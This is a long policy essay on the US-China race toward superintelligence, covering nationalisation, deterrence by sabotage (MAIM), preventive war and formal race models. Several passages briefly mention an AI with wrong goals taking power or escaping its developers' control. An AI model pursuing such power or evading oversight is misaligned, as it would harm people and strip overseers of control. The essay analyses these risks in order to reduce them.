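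Security clearances for researchers would make spying harder, but they would also exclude some of the best people. China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, Segal notes, and American companies employ many researchers from abroad. Those who couldn't get a clearance might go to work in another country.

The Defense Production Act offers a faster route, because it lets the president compel companies to accept national defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the government might use it to claim so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would come close to nationalisation without buying any companies, and would force other chip customers to wait, though people dispute whether the law allows it without approval from Congress or the courts. The Pentagon's threat to use the act against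 Anthropic also shows how easily officials could use it to pressure a company in a contract dispute.

Aschenbrenner expects a public-private consortium in which companies would pool their chips and researchers under government security rules but keep their own engineers and managers. He concedes that this would give private firms an unprecedented role in a weapon of mass destruction, since companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. The government would also depend on a single supplier, which it could hardly threaten to replace.

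Full nationalisation would settle who was in charge, but it would be enormously expensive. The constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and Anthropic alone would cost almost $2 trillion at its November valuation. A president would probably also need authorisation from Congress, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Harry Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills without it, even during the Korean War. And if the government did buy the companies, their researchers would be free to resign.

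### One project or several?

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a 2024 note by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, compares a single project with several competing ones. A merger would end the race among Western companies, but some of their rivalry is useful because competitors look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to appear more responsible. Forethought thinks regulation could curb the worst of the racing without merging the companies.

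The effect on the contest with China is harder to predict. Pooling chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause later. But bureaucratic delays could cancel the gain, and China might pool its own chips in response. It might also be hard to stop the project for safety if politicians had created it to beat China, however long its lead.

A single project would have fewer computer systems to defend, but it would attract more determined attacks. Suppose each of three companies has a 10 percent chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft is then 27 percent, so a single project would be safer even if its own risk were 20 percent. But if government help cut each company's risk to 3 percent, the combined risk would fall to about 9 percent, and the single project would be less safe. The security case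 for merging therefore depends on whether the government can protect several companies at once. Forethought thinks it can, but admits it has no special expertise in security.

Forethought leans against a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. With several projects, engineers at one company have the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing at another, and customers can choose between suppliers. A single project's rules could include checks, but Forethought has seen no plan that would reliably stop the project from ignoring them once it was powerful enough. Its best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, though it calls this very uncertain.

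Forethought also doubts that centralisation is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can share the market and both make a profit. The government could also limit the leader's lead by making it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the compute used for its best one. In one compromise, a central project would only do the initial training and safety tests, and private companies would adapt and sell models slightly behind its best. Customers could still choose between companies, but only the central project would have the most powerful model.

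### A project that could stop

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. Drawing on interviews with experts, she asks what would make such a project less dangerous, and proposes seven features:

- channels for staff to report dangers and dissent, with protection for whistleblowers
- rules for pausing work in an emergency
- a civilian board of technical experts with legal power to block new models
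- auditors, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe at each stage
- an office that tracks foreign progress and plans for crises
- a separate programme to develop ways of verifying international agreements
- limits on how far AI may speed up the project's own research

The pause would work like the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line. A junior researcher who saw something alarming could have a designated colleague halt a training run immediately. A written justification would follow within the hour, and a credible warning would reach the board and a senior official within several more hours. If nobody had resolved the problem by then, the board would decide whether to resume the run. Even without an alarm, each new model would have to pass several checkpoints, where a supermajority of the board would have to agree that it was safe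 to continue.

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that these rules would delay AGI until the science of testing AI improves. This delay is also the main political obstacle to the rules, because Congress would be paying for a project to beat China while giving a board of experts the power to hold it back. Nuclear power is a partial precedent, since a single agency both promoted and regulated the industry until Congress divided it in 1974.

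She wants a separate intelligence office because of what happened in the Manhattan Project. Several of its scientists later concluded that they had taken more risks because of inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. For example, they went ahead with the first test despite a small worry that it might ignite the atmosphere. Their original fear of Germany was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. But by the end of 1944, American investigators had learned from captured papers that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly everyone else carried on, and the first test took place two months after Germany surrendered.

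People working to win a race have reasons to believe that the other side is close behind, including to protect their budgets. An office outside the project would have less reason to exaggerate China's progress, though its reports would still go to politicians who had staked their reputations on winning.

### What state control could cost

Segal warns that if Washington overstepped in its dealings with AI companies, it would slow innovation and erode foreign trust in American technology.

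USCC, the commission that called for a Manhattan Project, quotes researchers who found that most of China's state-guided investment funds had fallen short of their ambitions because of unrealistic goals, bureaucracy, incompetent managers and fear of risk. It also credits state support for China's strength in batteries and electric cars, where money and large factories mattered a great deal. Superintelligence may need both scale and new ideas. A government could probably help with power stations and data centres, since it controls many of the permits. It is less likely to pick the right research ideas, and a merger would leave fewer independent teams trying different ones.

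The threat of a takeover could also discourage investors. *AI wars*, a July 2026 opinion column in the Hindustan Times, argues that the companies could lose either way: if their bets on superintelligence fail, they lose vast sums, and if the bets succeed, Washington may insist on monopolising the result. The worry is plausible, but spending on data centres suggests that it hasn't deterred investors much so far.

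Aschenbrenner replies that a state project would only delay civilian uses. Boeing built bombers for the military and then used what it learned to make the 707 airliner. Private companies could likewise sell civilian superintelligence once the most dangerous period had passed. But a company that had to wait several years would lose its customers to any foreign competitor that didn't have to wait.

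Allies might be among those customers. Segal writes that the European Union, Japan, South Korea and India are already trying to depend less on the United States and China. A health ministry that hesitates to send patients' records to an American company would hesitate even more if the company were part of an American defence project. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores an alternative in which several governments develop AGI together. Allies would have more reason to trust a project they helped to run, but giving each of them a real vote would complicate the single chain of command that Aschenbrenner wants.

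## Would China let the United States win?

The case for an American superintelligence, whether built by companies or the government, assumes that other countries will let the United States finish it. China has nuclear weapons, skilled hackers and good spies, and its leaders might use them against an American project if they thought its success would leave China defenceless. Several writers consider this assumption the main flaw in Aschenbrenner's plan, though they take superintelligence as seriously as he does.

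### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to defend itself look like threats to others, who respond in kind. Suppose a country builds a missile shield. Its neighbour can no longer rely on retaliation to deter an attack, so it builds more missiles. The first country then concludes that it was right to build the shield. Both have spent heavily and neither is safer, even if neither meant to attack.

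The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Frontier AI may come close to meeting both conditions. Claude Mythos Preview finds software flaws that its users can repair or exploit, so a Chinese official who knew that American agencies had the model still wouldn't know whether they meant to use it for defence or attack. If superintelligence let the leader disarm everyone else, as Aschenbrenner expects, attack would also be much easier than defence.

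### The Manhattan Trap

The case for racing can be turned against itself, according to Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*. They grant its assumptions and ask what a rival who shared them would do:

1. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, including the ability to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent.
2. Governments understand this, and they care about their own survival above all.
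3. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore see an American project that was close to success as a threat to its existence.
4. The rival would have to act before the project succeeded, because afterwards it would be helpless.
5. A limited attack on data centres or chip factories might not lead to nuclear war, and the rival could prefer that gamble to permanent subjection.
6. So the United States can't race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war between great powers.

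Anyone who wants to race needs the first two claims, since there is no reason for such a hurry without the first and no rival in the race without the second. The fifth claim is the most doubtful, because leaders might not dare to attack a nuclear power, whatever they feared. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, but the players weren't risking their own cities. They argue more convincingly that American advocates have given China and Russia reason to worry. Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991" is unlikely to reassure Chinese leaders, since 1991 was the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power and the country broke up.

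Katzke and Futerman consider and reject three ways America might race without this danger. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and America wouldn't need to. America might conceal how close it was, but the project would need too many chips, too many people and too much electricity to stay hidden. Or China might think it was winning, but then the race would be so close that America would have no lead to use for safety. Spying doesn't remove the danger either, because if Chinese spies can steal the work, China keeps pace, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

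They dismiss the first way out too quickly. Even if China isn't racing now, America could fear that it will later, as Aschenbrenner expects. So far Chinese leaders don't seem to be racing for superintelligence, or to be alarmed enough to consider attacking American data centres, and an American company might get most of the way there in the meantime. But the Communist Party's theory journal was discussing intelligence explosions by November 2026, so a plan that depends on Beijing's inattention may not work for much longer.

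Another response is to deny that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence, as James Fearon does in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He concludes that a rival's progress towards AGI justifies neither preventive strikes nor an intensive arms race. If he is right, war is less likely, but coming first is also worth much less.

The paper has two other arguments against racing. An AI able to overwhelm every army would be the worst one to lose control of, and a race would leave less time to learn how to control it. Even if the AI obeyed, it would give the few Americans in charge of it enough power over everyone else to end liberal democracy.

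Katzke and Futerman think two governments could race to superintelligence despite the danger because they are in a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back and races only for fear that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They illustrate the trust dilemma with invented scores, in which both sides get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. On these scores, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

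That result depends heavily on valuing a solo win at 2. A government confident of surviving any attack and controlling its AI might value it at 9, and would then need to be more than 50 percent sure of its rival's restraint. If it values a solo win at 11, no assurance is enough, and the two countries are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Some people in Washington would probably choose 11. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that conditions for cooperation could arise once a model of the race includes cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment, so the argument will persuade a government only if it believes in those risks.

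A government may believe it could lose control of superintelligence and still build it. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. A government that regards Chinese dominance as no better than human extinction will go ahead.

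### A deal offered from strength

Aschenbrenner knows that rivals might resort to sabotage. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that at first "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous", because there will be only a short time before the leader moves permanently out of reach. He proposes waiting until America is clearly going to win before offering China his settlement of shared benefits and noninterference. He argues that Chinese leaders will then know they can't win and will have to negotiate.

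Aschenbrenner doubts that an earlier treaty would hold. After the arms agreements of the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union each still had thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither would have gained much by secretly building a few more. If both had disarmed completely, a cheat with a few dozen bombs could have dictated terms to the other. He thinks AI is like the second case, because a secret head start of a few months might be decisive.

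The timing of Aschenbrenner's own offer is just as delicate, because it must come when China knows it will lose but can no longer prevent it. If the offer came earlier, China could still attack, and learning that America was about to win for good would give it the strongest possible reason to do so. America wouldn't need a deal if it waited any longer. The two-year lead he wants is roughly four times the lead most analysts measured in 2026.

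Trust is an even harder problem. Fearon explained in a 1995 article why states sometimes fight when both would prefer a deal. Suppose a war today would leave China with 30 percent of what it values, but once America has superintelligence, China could defend only 5 percent. America offers to let China keep 50 percent permanently, which both countries prefer to war. But once America has superintelligence, nothing can make it honour the offer. Unless China has some reason to believe the promise, it will fight now, because 30 percent is better than 5.

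*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, explains that China would have few reasons to expect restraint from a victorious United States. Delaney notes that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments that challenged its core interests, and that ordinary international pressure wouldn't restrain it after a decisive victory. America could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build an AI without that rule. But Delaney suspects that Washington would be reluctant to accept such a strict limit, and China would also need a way to verify it. America's self-interest might be a better safeguard. Even if the United States were certain to win, it might not think crushing China was worth it, particularly if a few Chinese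 warheads had survived.

Aschenbrenner's precedent is nuclear nonproliferation, in which America offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb. But America didn't impose that bargain on its main rival. The Soviet Union helped write the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and kept thousands of warheads. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer precedent. The United States, then the only nuclear power, offered to give up its bombs after an international authority had taken control of atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union wouldn't submit to inspection while America still had the bomb, and three years later it tested one of its own.

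### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, shares most of Aschenbrenner's premises but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because a state that alone had it could dominate the rest. An American project would threaten China's survival whether it succeeded or lost control of the AI, so China would have reason to sabotage it. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a version for general readers, predicts that MAIM will become the default as nations recognize the possibility.

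"Superintelligence Strategy" treats superintelligence as a grave matter of national security but opposes a race to monopolise it. The paper rejects a Manhattan Project for AI because that plan assumes rivals would accept permanent inferiority, or a risk of extinction, without trying to stop the project. Alexandr Wang signed the paper within two months of running an advertisement that told Trump America must win the AI war.

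The threats form a ladder. A government would begin by spying, and could go on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities against targets unconnected with AI. Starting at the bottom gives the other side a chance to back down. For this to remain stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors want several conditions to hold:

- Governments tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate.
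- Companies build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- Each side can see enough of the other's work, by spying or inspection, to avoid attacking a harmless project.
- Neither side protects its AI so well that sabotage becomes impossible.

The last condition conflicts with much other advice. Delaney points out that anyone who wants MAIM to work should not push companies to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity. But if Chinese spies can get into a laboratory, they can also steal its model weights, and other intruders might get in too.

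Deterrence is only one of the paper's three policies. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips, model weights and dangerous abilities away from terrorists and rogue states, by tracking the chips, guarding the weights and building safeguards into the models. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces, and making chips at home so that America depends less on Taiwan. A government could adopt both of these policies without trying to build superintelligence before its rivals, or without believing in MAIM.

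### Could a rival tell when to strike?

AI improves in small steps, so a dangerous advance is harder to recognize than a nuclear attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China could tell which step called for a response. Hendrycks has proposed a red line at fully automated research, with thousands of AIs designing the next generation by themselves. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies extreme risks from AI, replies in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this red line is about as late as anyone could react. A company could turn a model that writes ordinary software into an AI researcher very quickly, and the research might then move too fast for a rival to notice and respond.

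AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors admit in their MAIM proposal. They hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade governments to allow inspections, which would help. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspections to detect.

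Hendrycks and Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025) that, under most projections, automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to disrupt it. They also argue that a red line can work even if it is vague. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. They add that if two governments did misunderstand each other, a small act of sabotage would make the warning clear.

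Everyone notices a blackout, but faster AI progress is hard to detect, so the power grid is a poor comparison. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's help, could only roughly estimate how much AI progress there had sped up. Chinese intelligence would have to make a similar judgement from stolen documents and satellite pictures, and China would then have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power. Vague red lines can deter an American government that knows what it is doing and wants to avoid a conflict, but they do much less to stop China from attacking because it misjudged American progress.

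Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, thought the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase Mazarr repeats in a later essay (Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was fairly stable because each side could wait, knowing it could still retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a government that waits too long loses everything. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM works by pre-emption rather than retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

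### Would sabotage stop anything?

The RAND researchers don't think either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Subtler methods might only cause delays. If hackers corrupt a training run, the developer can go back to the last good copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected about 11 percent of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, America and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers could spread training over many sites or move it underground.

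Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's largest data centres give off too much heat to bury easily, that most laboratories have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting all three would take time and money away from research. They are probably right about the present, but the attacker's advantage may not last, since a government that took the threat seriously would start to disperse and harden its data centres, as the United States did with its missiles.

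The critics' best argument is that a country loses much the same thing whether it gives up its superintelligence project or carries on and a rival destroys it, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the rival could also do further harm by escalating, and that even a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less risky methods. To deter, then, the threat has to include something worse than losing the project, and such threats are more likely to start a war.

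Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration said in its 2018 nuclear review that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. A missile fired from China at a data centre in Tennessee would be even more dangerous, since American commanders might not know until it landed whether its warhead was nuclear.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that much of this is a complaint about racing to superintelligence, not about MAIM. They have a point, because a country could want to sabotage an enemy's weapon even if *Superintelligence Strategy* had never been published, and talking about red lines in advance should reduce misunderstandings. But the advice to leave data centres exposed is a choice, and RAND researchers have recommended the opposite. Mazarr wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI, and to disperse and protect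 their own in case the promise is broken. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes deterring conflict by making AI infrastructure more resilient.

This is good advice if superintelligence arrives gradually, as Mazarr expects, because no rival would then face a sudden choice between attack and defeat. If one country could leap ahead within months, better protection would mostly shield that country. Abecassis proposes that governments draw red lines much earlier, when advanced chips are made or concentrated in data centres, steps that outsiders can see. He has since helped to draft a treaty to halt dangerous advances altogether (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

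Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that it will then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that America will then back down instead of risking a world war. Together, these imply about a 25 percent chance that all three happen, and a 17 percent chance that China carries out such attacks and America does not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but a risk of that size would be a strong argument against any plan that depends on China not interfering.

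### What governments have done before

Preventive war means fighting now because a rival is likely to be stronger later, and great powers have done it. In 1914 German generals feared that Russia's rearmament would make it unbeatable within about three years, and many of them preferred to fight at once. In 1941 Japan attacked Pearl Harbor while an American embargo was draining its oil reserves and the United States was building a much larger fleet. The United States now risks provoking China in a similar way by restricting its supply of chips, though China can live without the best chips far more easily than Japan could without oil.

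Governments have been more careful about attacking rivals since they acquired nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and America and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but none of the countries attacked had the bomb. American officials discussed attacking the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s, China's in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, but America held back each time and all three countries later tested a weapon. Even a successful strike may not stop a country from pursuing the bomb, since Iraq responded to the loss of its reactor by expanding its nuclear programme in secret.

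President Reagan's plan for a missile shield, announced in 1983, is the nearest parallel to a superintelligence project. If the shield had worked, it would have removed the Soviet deterrent. The Soviet Union protested, studied ways to get past the shield and tried to negotiate it away, but didn't attack the laboratories developing it. The shield never came close to working, so Soviet leaders never had to choose between going to war and losing their deterrent. Still, no state is known to have bombed a nuclear-armed rival to stop it developing a new weapon. The Iranian example that Hendrycks and Khoja use isn't an exception, because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

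China may also see no need to attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that China might let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it can and try to put the technology to better use. A preventive attack would then be counterproductive. That strategy would fit China's present emphasis on spreading AI through its economy. Mueller also warns, drawing on Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that a state that already had AGI could attack its competitors to keep its advantage.

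Judging by the record, China is much more likely to use hacking, theft and deniable sabotage than missiles. States already hack and steal from each other in peacetime. Chinese leaders would probably need to be very confident that the United States was about to gain a power they could never resist before they openly attacked American soil. American advocates of a decisive lead are the people who most want Chinese leaders to believe this.

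### Taiwan

China could damage American AI without attacking the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, including most of Nvidia's, and the island lies about 100 miles from the Chinese coast. Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine that most of the world's uranium had been in Berlin in 1960. He also notes that many forecasts put both AGI and China's readiness to invade Taiwan in 2027.

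A blockade or invasion of Taiwan would stop new chips from reaching American companies, but their existing chips would keep working, so it would be a slow way to win a race. If an intelligence explosion takes a few months, China would have to act well before it begins, when the evidence that it is coming is weakest. If the race lasts a decade, America could lose most of its advantage in compute without Taiwan's factories. China would suffer too, because it depends on foreign trade and on some of the same factories, which it couldn't expect to capture in working order.

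China has claimed Taiwan since 1949 and could go to war over it for reasons unrelated to AI, but AI could change the timing. If Chinese leaders thought American superintelligence would make Taiwan impossible to take, they might act sooner. Taiwan's chip factories give American leaders another reason to defend the island. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building replacements in the United States. That would make America less vulnerable to a blockade, but it might also lead Beijing to doubt that America would still fight for Taiwan.

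Once the two countries were at war over the island, they would be much less reluctant than usual to attack each other's territory. Delaney thinks strikes on American AI infrastructure would then seem less outlandish. Mueller adds that either side, whatever it believed about superintelligence, might attack the other's AI industry simply to weaken its economy or army.

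## Does leading the race make AI safer or more dangerous?

Even if no rival attacked it, an American superintelligence could escape its developers' control. Advocates of US leadership think a lead makes this less likely, because only a developer that is well ahead can slow down without being overtaken. Critics reply that racing for a lead takes away the time and caution that safety work needs. Both could be right, because a country can lead without racing, and racing may not gain it much of a lead.

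### What a lead could buy

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects grave safety risks during the intelligence explosion. Developers might need to stop for six months to make sure they could trust their AI, or use a large share of their chips to study how to control it. A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so he thinks it would almost certainly keep racing.

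America currently leads by roughly half a year, so a six-month stop would use up its entire lead. Aschenbrenner would take that as a reason to lengthen the lead.

Advocates can also argue that safety research depends on having powerful models. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument before opposing it. Methods that control a weak model may fail on a strong one, so researchers need strong models to study. Strong models might also do much of the work on alignment, the problem of making AI act as its developers intend. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is among those who hope so, though he has also called a race to self-improving AI risky (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). If this argument is right, researchers would learn fairly little from years of waiting with weaker models.

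### Two ways to get ahead

A country can lengthen its lead by speeding itself up or by slowing its rival down, and the difference matters for safety. Suppose an American company could finish a superintelligence in three years and a Chinese company in four. If the American company stops just short of finishing, it has four years for safety work before the Chinese company finishes. If it speeds up so that it could finish in two years, its lead grows from one year to two, but it still has four years in all. It spends more of that time with a nearly finished superintelligence to study.

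Advocates would prefer to have the powerful model early because they think the later years are worth more. But if faster American development frightened China into hurrying, or gave it better models to copy, the Chinese company might finish in three years and the Americans would lose a year of safety work. Chip controls that delayed China until the fifth year would give the Americans an extra year. Someone who cares mainly about safety therefore has a better reason to support chip controls and good security than to support faster American development.

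Speeding up also helps only if the leader actually stops. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as making speed the main aim of AI policy, which leads a country to avoid any rule that might slow it down. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it, so they know less about how to control models at each level of ability. Competition also tempts companies to use their AI workers to make models more capable instead of safer.

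Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous abilities or hidden aims. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that compares the most capable AI a developer has with the most capable AI it can handle safely. A test can warn the developer that its AI is about to exceed that safe limit, but the warning is useless if a race keeps the developer from stopping. Racing therefore makes existing safety research less valuable and leaves less time to do more.

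Alignment wouldn't be enough anyway. An AI that obeyed perfectly would remove only one of the five dangers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe:

- An AI with the wrong goals takes power.
- The people who control an obedient AI use it to take power.
- A frightened rival starts a preventive war.
- One disruption after another weakens society until it can't recover.
- Competition leads people to hand over decisions to AI until nobody can take them back.

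Dealing with the last four requires laws, agreements and public debate as well as engineering, and parliaments don't work much faster when AI development speeds up.

A race also encourages secrecy. Rendall and colleagues worry that it would prevent a proper public debate and stop American and Chinese researchers from working together on safety. The advocates' plan includes some secrecy, since a lead won't last if rivals can copy the leader's work. But security against spies can easily exclude people who might notice a laboratory's mistakes. For example, Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment make it hard for the public, as well as competitors, to judge how fast the company is moving.

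Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States would use a lead as Aschenbrenner hopes. He assumed that Washington would want a safety regime, but the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China.

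### How much caution can a leader afford?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, use a simple model to work out how far the leader of a race would cut its precautions. Three quantities matter:

- **Capability** is how good a team is at building AI.
- **Safety level** runs from 0, for no precautions, to 1, for complete precautions. It is also the chance that the team's AI will work as intended. Otherwise the result is a disaster.
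- **Enmity** is how much a team minds its rival succeeding. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the higher score finishes first. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and its rival's success at 1 minus its enmity toward that rival.

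Suppose there are two teams, and each knows how capable the other is. Call the leader's safety level *s*, its lead in capability *d* and the enmity between the teams *e*. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety level to just under *s* − *d*, which is then also its chance of a good outcome. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

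*s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would cut corners and overtake it.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

For example, when the lead is 0.2 and the enmity 0.5, the follower could win by cutting its safety level to just under 0.2, but its chance of success would then be slightly less than 20 percent. Letting the leader win at a safety level of 0.4 is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, to the follower, so it gains nothing by cutting safety.

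Doubling the lead reduces the chance of disaster exactly as much as halving the enmity, and doing both would lower it to 20 percent. Advocates can fairly cite the model in favor of a larger lead, but how a country gains that lead also matters. If it raised its lead from 0.2 to 0.3 by methods that doubled the enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster would rise from 60 to 70 percent.

The model measures a lead relative to what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If taking every precaution delays a team by ten months, a lead of 0.2 equals two months. With enmity at 1, a six-month lead leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster, while a two-year lead lets the leader take every precaution. The model expresses mathematically the contrast Aschenbrenner draws between a two-month lead and a two-year lead.

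The percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes that complete precautions always work, though nobody knows how to guarantee that for a superintelligence. It also assigns the teams' capabilities at random, so it leaves out the risks they might take to build a lead. Finally, it considers enmity only up to 1. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials might revive the Cold War attitude of "Better dead than Red", which would put enmity above 1.

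Adding teams to the race raises the risk. Armstrong and his co-authors also average the risk over every lead that chance might produce. When enmity is 1 and the gap between the most and least capable possible teams equals the ground a team loses by taking complete precautions, their formula gives an average risk of 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the risk is only 50 percent. Knowing more raises the risk because a team that can see its rival just behind it has a strong reason to cut corners. This doesn't count against inspections of each side's precautions, since the model deals only with knowledge of capability.

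An American AI company's nearest rival is usually another American company. GPT-5.5 quickly caught up with Claude Mythos Preview at hacking, so Anthropic couldn't count on using America's six-month lead over China to slow down and work on safety. OpenAI might overtake it long before a Chinese company did. The United States could use its whole lead for safety only if the leading companies slowed down together or the government merged them.

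### When would two governments race?

In Armstrong's model, everyone is already racing. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon ask when two governments would choose to accelerate. Each can develop AGI at an ordinary pace or a faster, riskier one. The country that develops it first receives a benefit *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because the risk of catastrophe rises. If only one accelerates, the other still has some chance *x*, below one half, of finishing first.

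Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and each accelerates whatever the other does. If the gain is less than *c*, mutual caution and a race are both stable.

Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a cautious country has a 30 percent chance of beating one that accelerates. If both countries are cautious, each has a 50 percent chance of winning and an expected value of 60. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance to 70 percent, which adds 0.2 × 80, or 16. If the added risk reduces the expected value of accelerating by 10, both countries accelerate and get 50 each, which is less than the 60 they would have had if both had been cautious. If the risk reduces it by 25, a country that accelerates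 alone gets 51, so it does better to stay cautious as long as its rival does.

Even then, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will do the same, as in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. In RAND's game this holds however great the risk is, because one reckless country creates all of it and a second adds none. That assumption strongly favours racing. If the second country added 20 to the loss, more than the 16 it would gain, it should stay cautious even while its rival raced. Two racers could well be more dangerous than one, since each might take fewer precautions in response to the other. The RAND researchers acknowledge that such a change would alter the game.

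The two countries are equals in this game, so it can't show directly what a lead is worth. But a country far enough ahead to win at an ordinary pace has little to gain from accelerating, which again favours the advocates. The game also leaves out disagreement about the risk. If Beijing put the cost at 25 and Washington put it at 10, Washington would accelerate, and Beijing would then have to follow.

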